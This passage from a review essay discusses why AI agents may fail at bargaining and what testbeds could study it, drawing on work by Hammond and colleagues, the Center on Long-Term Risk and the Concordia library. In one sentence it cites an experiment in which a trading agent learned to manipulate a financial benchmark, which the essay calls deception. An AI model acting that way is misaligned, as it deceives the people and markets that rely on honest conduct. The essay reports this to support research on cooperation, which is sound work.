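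Their evidence is also uneven. They use GovSim's experiments to illustrate the danger to common resources, but rely on theory, including work by Fearon and by Myerson and Satterthwaite, to explain how private information makes bargaining fail. The experiment they cite next involves a trading agent that learned to manipulate a financial benchmark, which is deception but not a failed negotiation. They warn that progress in AI may not prevent bargaining failures by default, because these failures come from incentives rather than a lack of ability. If that is right, researchers cannot count on better models to make these tests unnecessary.

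Hammond and colleagues' main recommendations on evaluation are broad ones: test how well models cooperate, look for dangerous abilities that appear when systems interact, run more open-ended simulations and check how closely the results match real use. They do not single out a testbed for bargaining breakdown among these, but some of their more specific proposals would need one. For example, they suggest giving agents new ways to disclose and verify private information, and an experimenter could measure the benefit only in a game where agents would otherwise have reason to hide that information. They also doubt that a remedy that requires every developer to use the same learning algorithm will help in practice, which is a reason to test agents that have trained separately.

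The Center on Long-Term Risk worries that agents may start with different beliefs about each other's private information, and so disagree about whether a threat is credible. In the first section's example of a hidden cost, A makes the safe demand or risks a fight depending on what it believes about B. The Center's proposed remedy, collaborative game specification, would have agents agree on a common model of their situation before they bargain, including how likely each hidden fact is. The Center acknowledges that this would not resolve incompatible commitments. Testing the remedy would require agents with different starting beliefs, but most of the environments described so far give all agents the same beliefs or leave beliefs unspecified.

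The Center has also offered financial support, research fellowships and jobs to people who want to work on these problems. The Cooperative AI Foundation has put effort into a more general tool, Concordia, a Google DeepMind library for simulations in which a "game master" program runs the agents' world. The Foundation wrote a paper based on a contest that used Concordia, and its *Google DeepMind Releases Concordia Library v2.0* recommends a tutorial on designing evaluations with the new version. A researcher could use the library to build a game with secret costs or enforceable treaties, but it is unclear how much money, if any, has gone specifically to testbeds for bargaining breakdown.
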